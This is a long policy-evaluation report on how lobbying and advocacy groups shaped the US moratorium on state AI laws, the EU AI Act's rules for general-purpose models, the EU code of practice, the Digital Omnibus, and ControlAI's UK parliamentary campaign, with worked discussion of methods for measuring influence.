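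But some prominent opponents voiced larger fears. Greene said she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the *Terminator* films, and wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Two weeks before the vote, Salon (2025) reported that Bannon had been warning his audience about a "Big Bang" in AI. The article was about right-wing fears that machines would improve themselves beyond human control. Neither example is strong evidence about the Senate, because Greene sat in the House and also objected on grounds of states' rights, and on the decisive day Bannon and Davis mostly attacked an "AI amnesty" for tech companies.

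Fear of catastrophe could also have contributed through the campaigners. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and other safety groups helped build the coalition. If people who feared catastrophe helped persuade Blackburn that the deal would harm children, that fear was one of the causes, even if no senator shared it. Mowshowitz's view describes the senators' reasons fairly well, but it understates how much fear of catastrophe motivated some of the people lobbying them.

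### How long the win lasted

The win was provisional. In the same week, Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for the ban, promised to keep working towards preemption. By 17 November, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025), a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. That attempt also failed, and Trump turned to an executive order, which he signed on 11 December.

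The order followed threats to sue states over their AI laws and cut off their federal funding, which UnHerd (2025) had reported in November. Bannon's show campaigned against the order, much as it had against the ban in June, but Trump signed it. Bannon's listeners could flood the offices of wavering senators before a close vote, but an executive order needed no votes, so a tactic that contributed to one defensive win may be of little use in the next fight.

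In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 ban, it would replace state duties with federal ones, including public safety frameworks and penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

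This draft comes close to the narrower ban imagined in Transformer. It leaves alone many of the child-safety laws that had swayed Blackburn and preempts the laws that AI safety groups care about most. Even so, ARI's president called preemption a "generational mistake", and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that a narrow ban would pass easily, because the draft also contained new duties and had not yet become a formal bill.

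An evaluator should therefore give a defensive outcome both a start date and an end date. Congress enacted no general ban on state AI laws between July 2025 and late November 2026. The evaluator can credit the July campaign with a part in the first defeat, but the later defeats had their own causes, and the evaluator would have to harvest each as a separate outcome.

California and New York might well have passed their later AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, even if the Senate had kept the ban in July. The Senate's version applied only to states that accepted the new funding, and rich states could have refused it. Obsolete calculated that New York's share of the existing broadband programme was equivalent to 0.3% of its state budget, compared with 22% for Montana. The vote probably mattered more in poorer, rural states, which would have found the money harder to turn down.

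By 29 November 2026, the dispute had shifted to whether a federal law should set a floor that states could exceed or a single standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes Congress as weighing a floor while the tech industry pressed for uniform rules. The privacy group EPIC, which had welcomed the 2025 vote, had contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A floor would preserve most of what the ban's opponents won in 2025. A law like the June draft would undo much of the win for AI safety groups but leave their child-safety allies largely unaffected.

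## The EU AI Act: civil society, industry and the rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, had no rules for such models. Negotiators agreed on the rules in December 2023, after AI safety groups, American tech companies and European start-ups lobbied over them.

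This section tests three claims about who shaped the result. The first is that the Future of Life Institute and other non-profits helped bring general-purpose models into the law. The second is that US companies weakened the duties. The third is that two start-ups, Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany, caused a late retreat by working through their governments. The tests use public sources to illustrate the methods and are not a formal evaluation.

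### How the rules changed

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position, then settle their differences in private talks called trilogues. Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the one in the chair, called the presidency, drafts the Council's compromises.

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems into levels of risk and put strict requirements on the high-risk ones, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. A system's level depended on its intended use. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, because the same model could power a spam filter or a tool for screening job applicants. The lasting dispute was whether the duties should fall on the model's developer or on the company that built a product with it.

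*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang 2025), an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, compares the successive drafts with companies' position papers. The table below draws mainly on this thesis.

| Text | Rules for general-purpose models | Who had asked for this |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None specifically | Not applicable |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | The Act applies only if a model has an intended use that the Act covers, or is part of a system that it covers | No documented request, but it fits companies' later argument that duties should depend on use |
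| French presidency, June 2022 | The Act covers the models by default and applies some high-risk duties directly, unless the developer rules out all high-risk uses | The Future of Life Institute had asked for default coverage in May, with stricter duties |
| Council position, December 2022 | The models stay in the Act, but the Commission sets their duties later | Google had opposed the French approach; governments wanted a say in how the duties would apply |
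| Parliament position, June 2023 | Developers of "foundation models" have direct duties on risk, data, documentation and copyright | Non-profits had asked for duties on developers; companies had opposed a high-risk label for all the models |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | No binding duties, only a code of conduct and "model cards" that describe each model | Mistral and Aleph Alpha had opposed strict regulation of models |
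| Final deal, December 2023 | Most developers have documentation and copyright duties; those whose models pose "systemic risk" have more | Parliament had wanted binding duties; Microsoft had suggested a tier based on computing power |

The final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations in total. (Wang mistakenly gives the figure as operations per second.) Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Wang estimated that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the threshold at the time.

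### Bringing the models into the law

Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* describes the Slovenian article as the earliest hint of a gap in the original scheme. But that provision mostly kept general-purpose models out of the Act, so the first claim has to account for the French draft of June 2022, which brought them in.

A month before the French draft, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed wording for the new rules. The institute wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems by default, developers to assess foreseeable misuse, and an outside body to help check each system before it went on the market. The French draft included the default coverage, and the claim passes a hoop test because the request came before the change.

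The same paper reports that others were also working on the issue. The French presidency was already reviewing governments' comments on the Slovenian article, committees in the Parliament had suggested their own amendments, and the German member Axel Voss had proposed a version of default coverage. Wang also found that a Google vice-president had spoken in April against treating general-purpose models as high-risk. The idea was therefore circulating before the institute published its paper. The institute may have contributed earlier, since it had sent the Commission feedback on the proposal in 2021, but there is no public evidence that Slovenian or French officials used that feedback.

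The institute's later requests give a better idea of how much it shaped the details. Brakel and Uuk (2023, *FLI Position Paper*) asked negotiators to put the duties in the Act itself instead of leaving them to the Commission, and to create an AI Office. They got both, although the office is part of the Commission rather than the separate agency they wanted. They also asked for outside assessments, checks by developers on how customers were using their models, and one set of duties covering all general-purpose systems. The final Act requires neither the assessments nor the customer checks, and it has two tiers of duties instead of one set.

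Other groups wanted the models covered for their own reasons. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* announced a policy brief against an exemption, written with researchers from several organisations and backed by more than 50 signatories. Crediting all this work to the Future of Life Institute would exaggerate its role, but an evaluator who tested each group separately might miss their combined effect.

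The dates rule out the main rival explanation, which is that general-purpose AI was included because of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives this explanation in *A view from Brussels*. The French draft was five months older than ChatGPT. The text of the Council's position was also out on 25 November, five days before the launch, though ministers adopted it only on 6 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* describes a heated debate over such systems and names GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion as examples, but not ChatGPT.

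ChatGPT explains what Parliament did in 2023 much better. The Council had postponed the duties, and they might have stayed postponed if the technology had remained obscure. Tech Policy Press credits the urgency ChatGPT created with shaping Parliament's tier for foundation models. ChatGPT and the non-profits' advocacy could both belong to the causal package behind the binding duties, since Brakel and Uuk used ChatGPT's rapid spread to argue for settling the duties immediately.

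It is plausible that non-profits helped bring general-purpose models into the law, but the evidence is moderate at best for the groups together and weak for the Future of Life Institute alone. Dated French drafts from the spring of 2022 would be the most useful additional evidence. If a draft from before the institute contacted the presidency already included default coverage, the institute could have supported the decision but not prompted it.

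### Whether US companies weakened the duties

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) studied 505 submissions to an early Commission consultation, held in 2020. It used descriptive statistics and regression to compare businesses with non-profits, unions, research institutes and others. All types of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses were less worried about AI and favoured laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

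The study measured organisations' preferences, not their influence. It covered only organisations located in the EU and took place before the dispute over general-purpose models began, so it is at most indirect evidence of what American companies wanted from the rules for those models.

Google told the Commission in a June 2022 position paper that it would accept duties to document its models and inform customers, but objected to placing most of the burden on developers. In July it argued that some high-risk requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice. By late September the Czech presidency, which had succeeded the French one, had replaced the directly applicable duties with ones the Commission would set 18 months after the Act took effect.

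Wang presents this delay as a response to pressure from companies and trade groups, but some of that pressure came too late to have caused it. A US government paper supporting the companies was dated October and commented on the September revisions. Microsoft and 22 other companies and research bodies wrote to the Czech presidency in November. This later lobbying could have helped keep the delay in the text, but only earlier efforts, such as Google's, could have helped introduce it. The Czech presidency said its reason for the delay was to involve the member states fully in deciding how the requirements would apply.

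*The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, concluded that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results". The companies got a delay, but the Council kept general-purpose models in the Act, although Google had wanted it to cover only systems intended for high-risk uses.

OpenAI's most visible intervention seems to have failed. On 24 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later. Parliament's committees had already approved their text on 11 May, and the full Parliament adopted strict duties for foundation models in June. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP who worked on the law, said she and her colleagues should not let American companies blackmail them.

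OpenAI and Microsoft may have achieved more in private. Both had argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. By June they had replaced that proposal with separate duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) described the change as an apparent success for the companies, but Wang wrote that Parliament had resisted them.

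They disagree because one compares the June text with the negotiators' idea in March, which was stricter, and the other compares it with the Council's position, which was milder. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither explains why the high-risk label disappeared. Voss had objected that the label would cover many activities that were "not risky at all", and lawmakers could have reached that view without being lobbied.

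The companies' requests in the autumn of 2023 had mixed results. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the final Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used for training. Microsoft had more success when it asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, since the final Act lets developers carry out the required tests themselves. The US government had asked in August for a weaker change that would have required experts to be only "sufficiently" independent.

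Microsoft also suggested in October that negotiators use computing power to separate the most advanced models from the rest. The Commission put a computing threshold in a compromise text on 20 November. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October, is another obvious source for the idea, since it set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and the Commission's first version used the same number. The sequence is therefore weaker evidence of Microsoft's influence than it first appears.

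There is moderate evidence that US companies helped delay the duties in 2022 and remove the independent experts in 2023. The evidence is too weak to say that US companies caused the weakening as a whole, because European companies and several governments also wanted much of it.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and congruence analysis

In October 2023 the negotiators seemed close to a compromise. The Spanish presidency proposed stricter duties for a small class of highly capable models. On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy told a Council working group that they opposed any binding duties on foundation models. They set out their alternative in a joint paper on 19 November. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so with one more member state they could have blocked the law in the Council. Time pressure also strengthened their position, because Spain's presidency ended in December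 and the European elections were due the following June.

Wang argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha brought about the change through their home governments. The thesis combines process tracing with congruence analysis, a method for judging which of several explanations best fits a case. The evaluator works out what each explanation predicts, compares those predictions with what happened, and then compares the explanations with each other.

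In congruence analysis, unlike process tracing, researchers judge how well an explanation fits the case as a whole. This is useful when the causal steps are hidden, as they are in private talks between ministers and companies. Its weakness is that an explanation can fit the facts well and still be wrong.

Wang used the method to ask why two small companies succeeded where much larger American ones had not.

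| Possible reason for the start-ups' success | What it predicts | What Wang found | Wang's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access to their governments | The start-ups meet leaders whom US companies rarely meet | Mistral attended a dinner hosted by President Macron; Aleph Alpha had at least 12 meetings with members of the German government | Supported |
| Different tactics or arguments | The start-ups lobby in a different way | Both groups used private meetings and public warnings, and both said that strict rules would harm Europe's competitiveness | Rejected |
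| More credible information | Officials trust the start-ups more | Ministers repeated similar arguments, but the start-ups supplied less technical detail than the US companies | Partly supported, on indirect evidence |

The second row shows the method working well. Since both groups said much the same things, their arguments can't explain why one did better.

A more basic problem with the design is that all three explanations assume the start-ups succeeded, so comparing them tests how the start-ups did it, not whether they did. A fairer test would include a fourth explanation, in which the governments already wanted lighter rules and welcomed the start-ups' support without being swayed by it.

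The evidence for privileged access is also less clear than the table suggests. Wang found few records of US companies lobbying national governments directly. But Corporate Europe Observatory obtained documents from the Swedish government showing that Google and Microsoft had sent position papers to member states during the trilogues. Meta had given them a 134-page document with suggested wording for dozens of provisions. The start-ups probably had better personal access, but the American companies had some access too, and few of their contacts would be public without requests for government documents.

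The claim that the start-ups shaped the final law assumes that they influenced the three governments and that the governments influenced the negotiations. The second step is much better documented. The joint paper is direct evidence of what the governments wanted, and its proposal for model cards appeared almost immediately in the Commission's November compromise, which also set the high threshold of 10^26 operations. The governments' resistance almost certainly affected the negotiations.

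The best evidence for the first part comes from Germany. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet meeting in August 2023, and an investigation by the transparency group LobbyControl, which Wang cites, found that ministers had discussed in detail the company's arguments against strict regulation of models. In France, Cédric O had been digital minister before he became an adviser to Mistral, and according to Wang he moved from supporting stronger regulation to opposing much of it. That shift is easy to explain by his new interests, and it isn't evidence that he changed the government's position.

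Wang acknowledges that EU secrecy left gaps in the documents and that the evidence for the start-ups' influence is somewhat thin.

### Industrial aims and legal drafting

The governments had reasons of their own to protect European AI companies. A Commission briefing for a meeting with Mistral in 2023 noted that 73% of foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China. France wanted a European competitor to ChatGPT and hoped Mistral would become one. Officials with those aims might have opposed strict duties even if nobody from Mistral had asked them to.

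Italy's position is some evidence for this explanation, since neither start-up was Italian. Italy may have joined for the sake of its own industry or to support its larger neighbours. Other European companies also lobbied. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says that O, together with the chairman of Airbus and a venture capitalist, initiated an open letter against the rules, which 150 European companies signed. The article also reports that French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, after which Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

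On the other hand, France's behaviour had changed. Its presidency had drafted the Council's strictest version in June 2022, before Mistral existed. A presidency is supposed to mediate between governments, so the draft may not have reflected what France wanted, but the contrast with November 2023 is large. The simplest explanation is that industrial policy and lobbying worked together. The governments already wanted successful AI companies, and the start-ups' lobbying focused them on protecting particular companies from a particular rule.

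The claim that Mistral and Aleph Alpha caused the retreat is therefore too strong. There is good evidence that the three governments contributed to it and moderate evidence that the start-ups contributed to the governments' positions. If internal French and German briefing notes from the first half of 2023 showed that officials had decided to oppose binding duties before they first met the companies, the start-ups' contribution would look much smaller.

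A different explanation is that legal drafting removes many demands even without successful lobbying against them. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis from Leiden University, compares beliefs expressed in the 2020 consultation with the adopted Act. Beliefs about oversight, administrative responsibility and the design of regulation survived better than broad claims about ethics or strategy. Lake argues that drafters filter out what they can't turn into duties that authorities can enforce, and that this can happen without companies capturing the process.

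This thesis could explain why developers' duties mostly concern documents, tests and reports, but not the changes between June and December 2023. Parliament had already put its references to independent experts into legal language, so drafting them was not the problem. A threshold of 10^26 operations is no easier to enforce than one of 10^25. Lake does not offer the thesis as a causal account of influence, and the consultation it studies took place before the rules for general-purpose models were in dispute.

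### Choosing the baseline

Whether the December deal was a victory or a defeat for a group depends on which text the evaluator uses as the baseline.

| Baseline | How the final deal differs | Who seems to have won |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Binding duties where there had been none | Non-profits that wanted the models covered |
| Council position, December 2022 | Duties in the Act itself, but only light ones for most models | Parliament on the timing, companies on the weight |
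| Parliament position, June 2023 | Lighter duties for most models, and developers can do their own testing | US companies and European start-ups |
| Three governments' paper, November 2023 | Binding duties instead of a code of conduct | Parliament and the non-profits |

Critics of the Act tend to compare it with Parliament's text. An article in the Green European Journal describes that text as a strong proposal that ended in "relatively weak regulation of the largest foundation models" and diluted protection for human rights. *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2024; published in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in 2025), however, used process tracing to follow the protection of fundamental rights through the legislative process and found that Parliament had increased safeguards. The Council had the most influence over law enforcement, migration and national security, where governments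 were reluctant to give up power.

Both accounts can be right, because a safeguard can be stronger than in the Commission's proposal but weaker than Parliament wanted. Palmiotto's conclusions concern fundamental rights across the whole Act, so they can't be used to determine who shaped the duties for general-purpose models.

None of these baselines is the counterfactual. Parliament's text was an opening position for talks with 27 governments and was unlikely to become law unchanged even without lobbying, so an evaluator who counts each lost duty as a success for industry will exaggerate industry's influence. Starting from the 2021 proposal and crediting non-profits with every duty in the Act would exaggerate their influence, because by late 2023 ChatGPT was so prominent that the EU would probably have adopted some rules for general-purpose models without them.

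A better baseline is the last text before the effort began, together with some judgement about where the negotiations were heading. For the Future of Life Institute's paper of May 2022, that text is the Slovenian article, and the French draft a month later was a clear improvement on it from the institute's point of view. For the three governments' resistance, it is the Spanish proposal of October 2023, which already reserved the strictest duties for the most capable models. The retreat looks smaller against that proposal than against Parliament's text. Negotiators also reversed part of the retreat in December, when they covered more models by lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. However, the start-ups had been lobbying since the summer and may already have influenced the Spanish proposal, in which case this baseline would hide some of their effect.

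## The EU code of practice and the Digital Omnibus: comparing texts and counting meetings

The AI Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which experts appointed by the European Commission drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that reopened parts of the Act and of EU data protection law. Campaign groups say big tech companies shaped both texts. They rely mainly on two shortcuts, which need far fewer private records than process tracing. One measures access by counting meetings and seats. The other, preference attainment, measures how close a text comes to what each group asked for.

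### Counting meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory counted meetings about the AI Act in 2023. It found that 66% of those held by members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials were with corporate interests.

Meeting counts don't show whether the companies got what they wanted. Parliament, for example, adopted strict duties for foundation models in June 2023. A meeting may also take place after the decision, or with an official who already agrees with the company. The corporate share of meetings also combines American and European firms, which sometimes wanted different things.

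Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, warns against inferring a group's influence from how much it lobbies. Some groups lobby mainly to please their members. Others hardly need to lobby, because officials anticipate their reaction. Dür's example is farm policy, where the Commission probably considers farmers' likely objections before it proposes anything. He also cites an American project covering 98 issues, in which money was a weak predictor of success and businesses did only slightly better than other groups.

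Changes in disclosure rules can also distort comparisons over time. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) reports that Meta had met far-right MEPs 38 times in the current Parliament, compared with once in the previous one. But Parliament began requiring all its members to publish such meetings only in late 2023, near the end of the previous term, so some of the increase may come from more meetings being disclosed.

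### Measuring distance

Preference attainment puts each group's demand and the text on the same scale. If P is the group's position, D the draft before the lobbying and F the final text, two simple measures are:

distance from the outcome = |P − F|

movement towards the group = |P − D| − |P − F|

Suppose a draft rule gives AI developers 10 days to report a serious incident, the final rule gives them 15, and three groups had asked for different deadlines.

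| Group | Deadline it asked for | Distance from draft | Distance from final rule | Movement towards the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety charity | 3 days | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| Insurers | 15 days | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Developers | 30 days | 20 | 15 | +5 |

The insurers did best and the developers worst when measured by distance, even though the deadline moved toward the developers' position. The developers did as well as the insurers when measured by movement. Dür describes a third version, paired comparisons, in which the group closer to the outcome in each pair scores 1. (The article prints the inequality for this rule the wrong way round.) The insurers score 2, the charity 1 and the developers 0. As Dür notes, this version penalises groups with extreme positions.

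None of these scores measures influence. The insurers may have got exactly what they wanted by luck, without speaking to anyone. The developers may have asked for 30 days as a bargaining position when they would have been happy with 15, in which case they got everything they wanted despite having the worst distance score. The charity scored −5, but if officials would have settled on 25 days without it, it reduced the final figure by ten days.

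Groups lobbying on AI policy may ask for more than they want. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a study of responses to the Commission's early AI consultations, suggests that business associations may amplify their concerns in public when they are unsure that their private channels will work. An evaluator who took their published positions as what they really wanted would then underestimate their success.

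The scores also depend on what would have applied if nothing had passed, which political scientists call the reversion point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of lobbying success differ depending on whether they take the reversion point into account. If the alternative to the 15-day rule was no reporting duty, the charity gained a good deal even from a text that moved away from its position.

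A group can also win by keeping a law from being adopted, which leaves no final text to score. The Commission abandoned its AI Liability Directive, which would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. A study of adopted laws would leave out the directive and so miss any influence its opponents had.

Dür compares preference attainment with process tracing and with surveys that ask groups or experts who was influential. Surveys are easy to run but measure reputation. On EU trade policy, non-profits and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. Preference attainment can pick up secret lobbying, because influence should show in the outcome however it was exerted, but it doesn't reveal how that happened. It also treats all issues alike unless the evaluator weights them, yet a group that wins on only 20% of issues may have won on all the ones it cared about.

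He concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because records are missing, and that preference attainment tends to overestimate it. Combining the two methods may correct both errors, although he admits it is unclear what to do when their results conflict.

### Who was in the room for the code

The code gives developers ways to show that they comply with the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl, drew on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some anonymous. It found that the experts chairing the working groups held separate workshops for model developers. The reported list of invited organisations included 15 US companies, nearly half the total.

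About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, and participants voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The organisations could not unmute themselves or post comments during meetings. Non-profits got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

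Google had complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. Both sides' counts were correct, because developers made up less than a tenth of the nearly 400 approved organisations but were the only ones at the workshops. An evaluator who counts seats has to decide which meetings matter, and small workshops with the drafters probably matter more than crowded plenaries.

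According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had used the same channels. The separate workshops seem inconsistent with that claim. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* states that leading US companies also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

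Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls the process transparent and inclusive, while acknowledging the complaints about privileged access. Both can be true, since a process open to hundreds of groups can still give a few of them better access. The process was more open than the AI Act's own negotiation, which ended in private talks. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described it to the investigators as a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

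### What changed between the drafts

The second draft of the code separated systemic risks, which developers had to assess, from additional risks, which they only had to consider. It listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for it to be moved to the additional risks, and the third draft moved it.

The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because it appeared in their papers and not in the code. The papers that the investigators saw had gone to national governments, but independent experts were writing the drafts. The companies may well have made the same request in the workshops, but there are no public minutes. A rival explanation is that the experts accepted the legal argument that the draft went beyond the Act, or reached it themselves.

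The copyright changes followed the same pattern. The second draft required developers to carry out copyright checks on datasets they got from others, while the third called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had objected to the earlier wording.

The final code, published in July 2025, kept the change on discrimination. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks. The companies had mixed results on copyright. The final code dropped the measure on other people's datasets, but it requires signatories to put technical safeguards in place against output that infringes copyright, a firmer duty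 than the reasonable efforts required by the third draft.

By early August, according to Chatham House, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed and Google had committed to signing, but Meta had not. Google had earlier cast doubt on whether it would take part. The concessions may have persuaded it, or it might have signed a stricter code anyway. Meta had demanded significant changes and still did not sign, even though the text was changed in the direction it wanted.

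There is good evidence that developers had better access than other groups, and moderate evidence that their requests contributed to the changes in the third draft. The best test of the second claim would be the chairs' notes from the weeks between the two drafts. If the chairs had decided to move discrimination before any developer asked, the claim would be wrong about that change.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have a stake in the answer. Both campaign against corporate influence, and Corporate Europe Observatory found at least two of its own books in a pirated collection that Meta had used to train AI. Their stake is a reason to ask which requests they left out, though not to doubt the documents they quote.

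### Matching the Omnibus to lobby papers

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared eight changes in the Omnibus proposal with quotations from lobby papers. Five changes concerned data protection and online privacy, and three concerned the AI Act. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven of the eight as close to the positions of big tech companies. The two groups attributed the other change, a looser rule on automated decisions about people, mainly to insurers. The other seven comparisons are more credible because the groups also reported a case that didn't fit their main argument.

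Some matches are closer than others. Google had asked for an exemption from the cookie rules for "first-party audience measurement", and the Commission proposed a very similar one for services that measure their own audience for their own use. Google also wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests to see data held about them if answering took disproportionate effort. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse people who abuse the right to see their data. Both changes would weaken that right, but they use different tests, and the German government had also lobbied for the change.

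The comparison starts with what the Commission proposed and matches it to lobby papers that asked for it. To estimate a success rate, an evaluator would have to start with everything the companies asked for and count the refusals too. The same quotations include two requests that the Commission left out of its proposal. Meta wanted it to pause implementation of the whole AI Act, and DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest tech companies, wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether.

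A close match can also have a common cause, as with the New York governor's copy of California's law. The proposal to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems is an example. US tech companies and the Trump administration had pushed for a delay, but the chief executives of leading European companies had also called for a two-year pause in July 2025. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The Commission might therefore have proposed a delay even if it had never heard from Meta.

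The Business and Human Rights Centre's page *EU*, which tracks replies to the allegations, lists no response from Google, Meta or Microsoft. Their silence is weak evidence, since companies often ignore such requests whether or not the allegations are true.

### What became law

EU lawmakers split the package and dealt with the AI Act first. The amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The table traces the three AI Act changes from the lobby papers to the law.

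| Subject | What tech companies and their associations asked for | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registration of systems that a company has judged not to be high-risk | No registration | No registration | Registration, with less information required |
| Start of the duties for high-risk systems | At least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready | A delay linked to the standards, ending by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system | Fixed dates: December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
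| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allowed for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allowed beyond high-risk systems, where "necessary" | Allowed for other systems and models too, but only where "strictly necessary" and with safeguards |

The final text was less favourable to the companies than the Commission's proposal on registration and sensitive data, but it was more favourable on all three points than the reversion point, the law that would have applied if the talks had failed. Under that law, the duties for uses such as recruitment would have started on 2 August 2026. The amendment, which took effect six days earlier, delayed them by 16 months.

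The fixed dates are harder to score. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the duties will apply even if the standards aren't ready, which is less than the companies had asked for. But the Commission's proposal had the same two dates as its final deadlines, and it would have let the duties start sooner if the standards were ready early. Compared with the proposal, companies lost no time and may have gained some. Governments had their own reasons for wanting certainty. In comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential for everyone affected.

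Paul Weiss attributes the return of registration to objections from the EU's data protection authorities, and the date of their joint opinion, 20 January 2026, is consistent with that. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their analysis of influence on the Omnibus the same month and ended it by urging Parliament to reject the law. They were trying to influence the law they were studying, and may also have helped bring registration back.

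The law also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. No request for this ban appears in the lobby papers quoted in the January analysis, so an evaluator who compared the law only with those papers would miss one of its most important changes.

The data protection half is still under negotiation. The Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, as DigitalEurope had asked. In October 2026 the Council kept the existing definition instead, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council did accept another of the industry's priorities, a rule that companies may rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without asking for consent.

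Even this gain is smaller than the match with the lobby papers suggests. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that AI developers already often rely on legitimate interest, although the legality of doing so is disputed. The new rule would mainly give them legal certainty for what they already do. KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and talks with the Council can begin only after that.

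## ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament

ControlAI, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, persuaded 125 UK politicians to sign its statement in sixteen months. We need to compare that number with the signatures other campaigns collect to judge whether it is high. Evaluators call this benchmarking.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), by an online author called lgonza and a colleague, compares ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on the draft. The authors disclose these ties and invite criticism.

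### How the campaign recruited politicians

According to the evaluators, ControlAI's staff began writing to politicians they had never met in December 2024. They briefed those who agreed to a meeting on the risk that AI could cause human extinction, then asked them to sign. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, with the equivalent of about three full-time staff working on UK politicians. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. Two Lords debates followed in January 2026, and in March a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government bill.

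About 48.5% of the politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. This rate is weak evidence of how persuasive the briefings were. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and the evaluators don't report how many ignored it.

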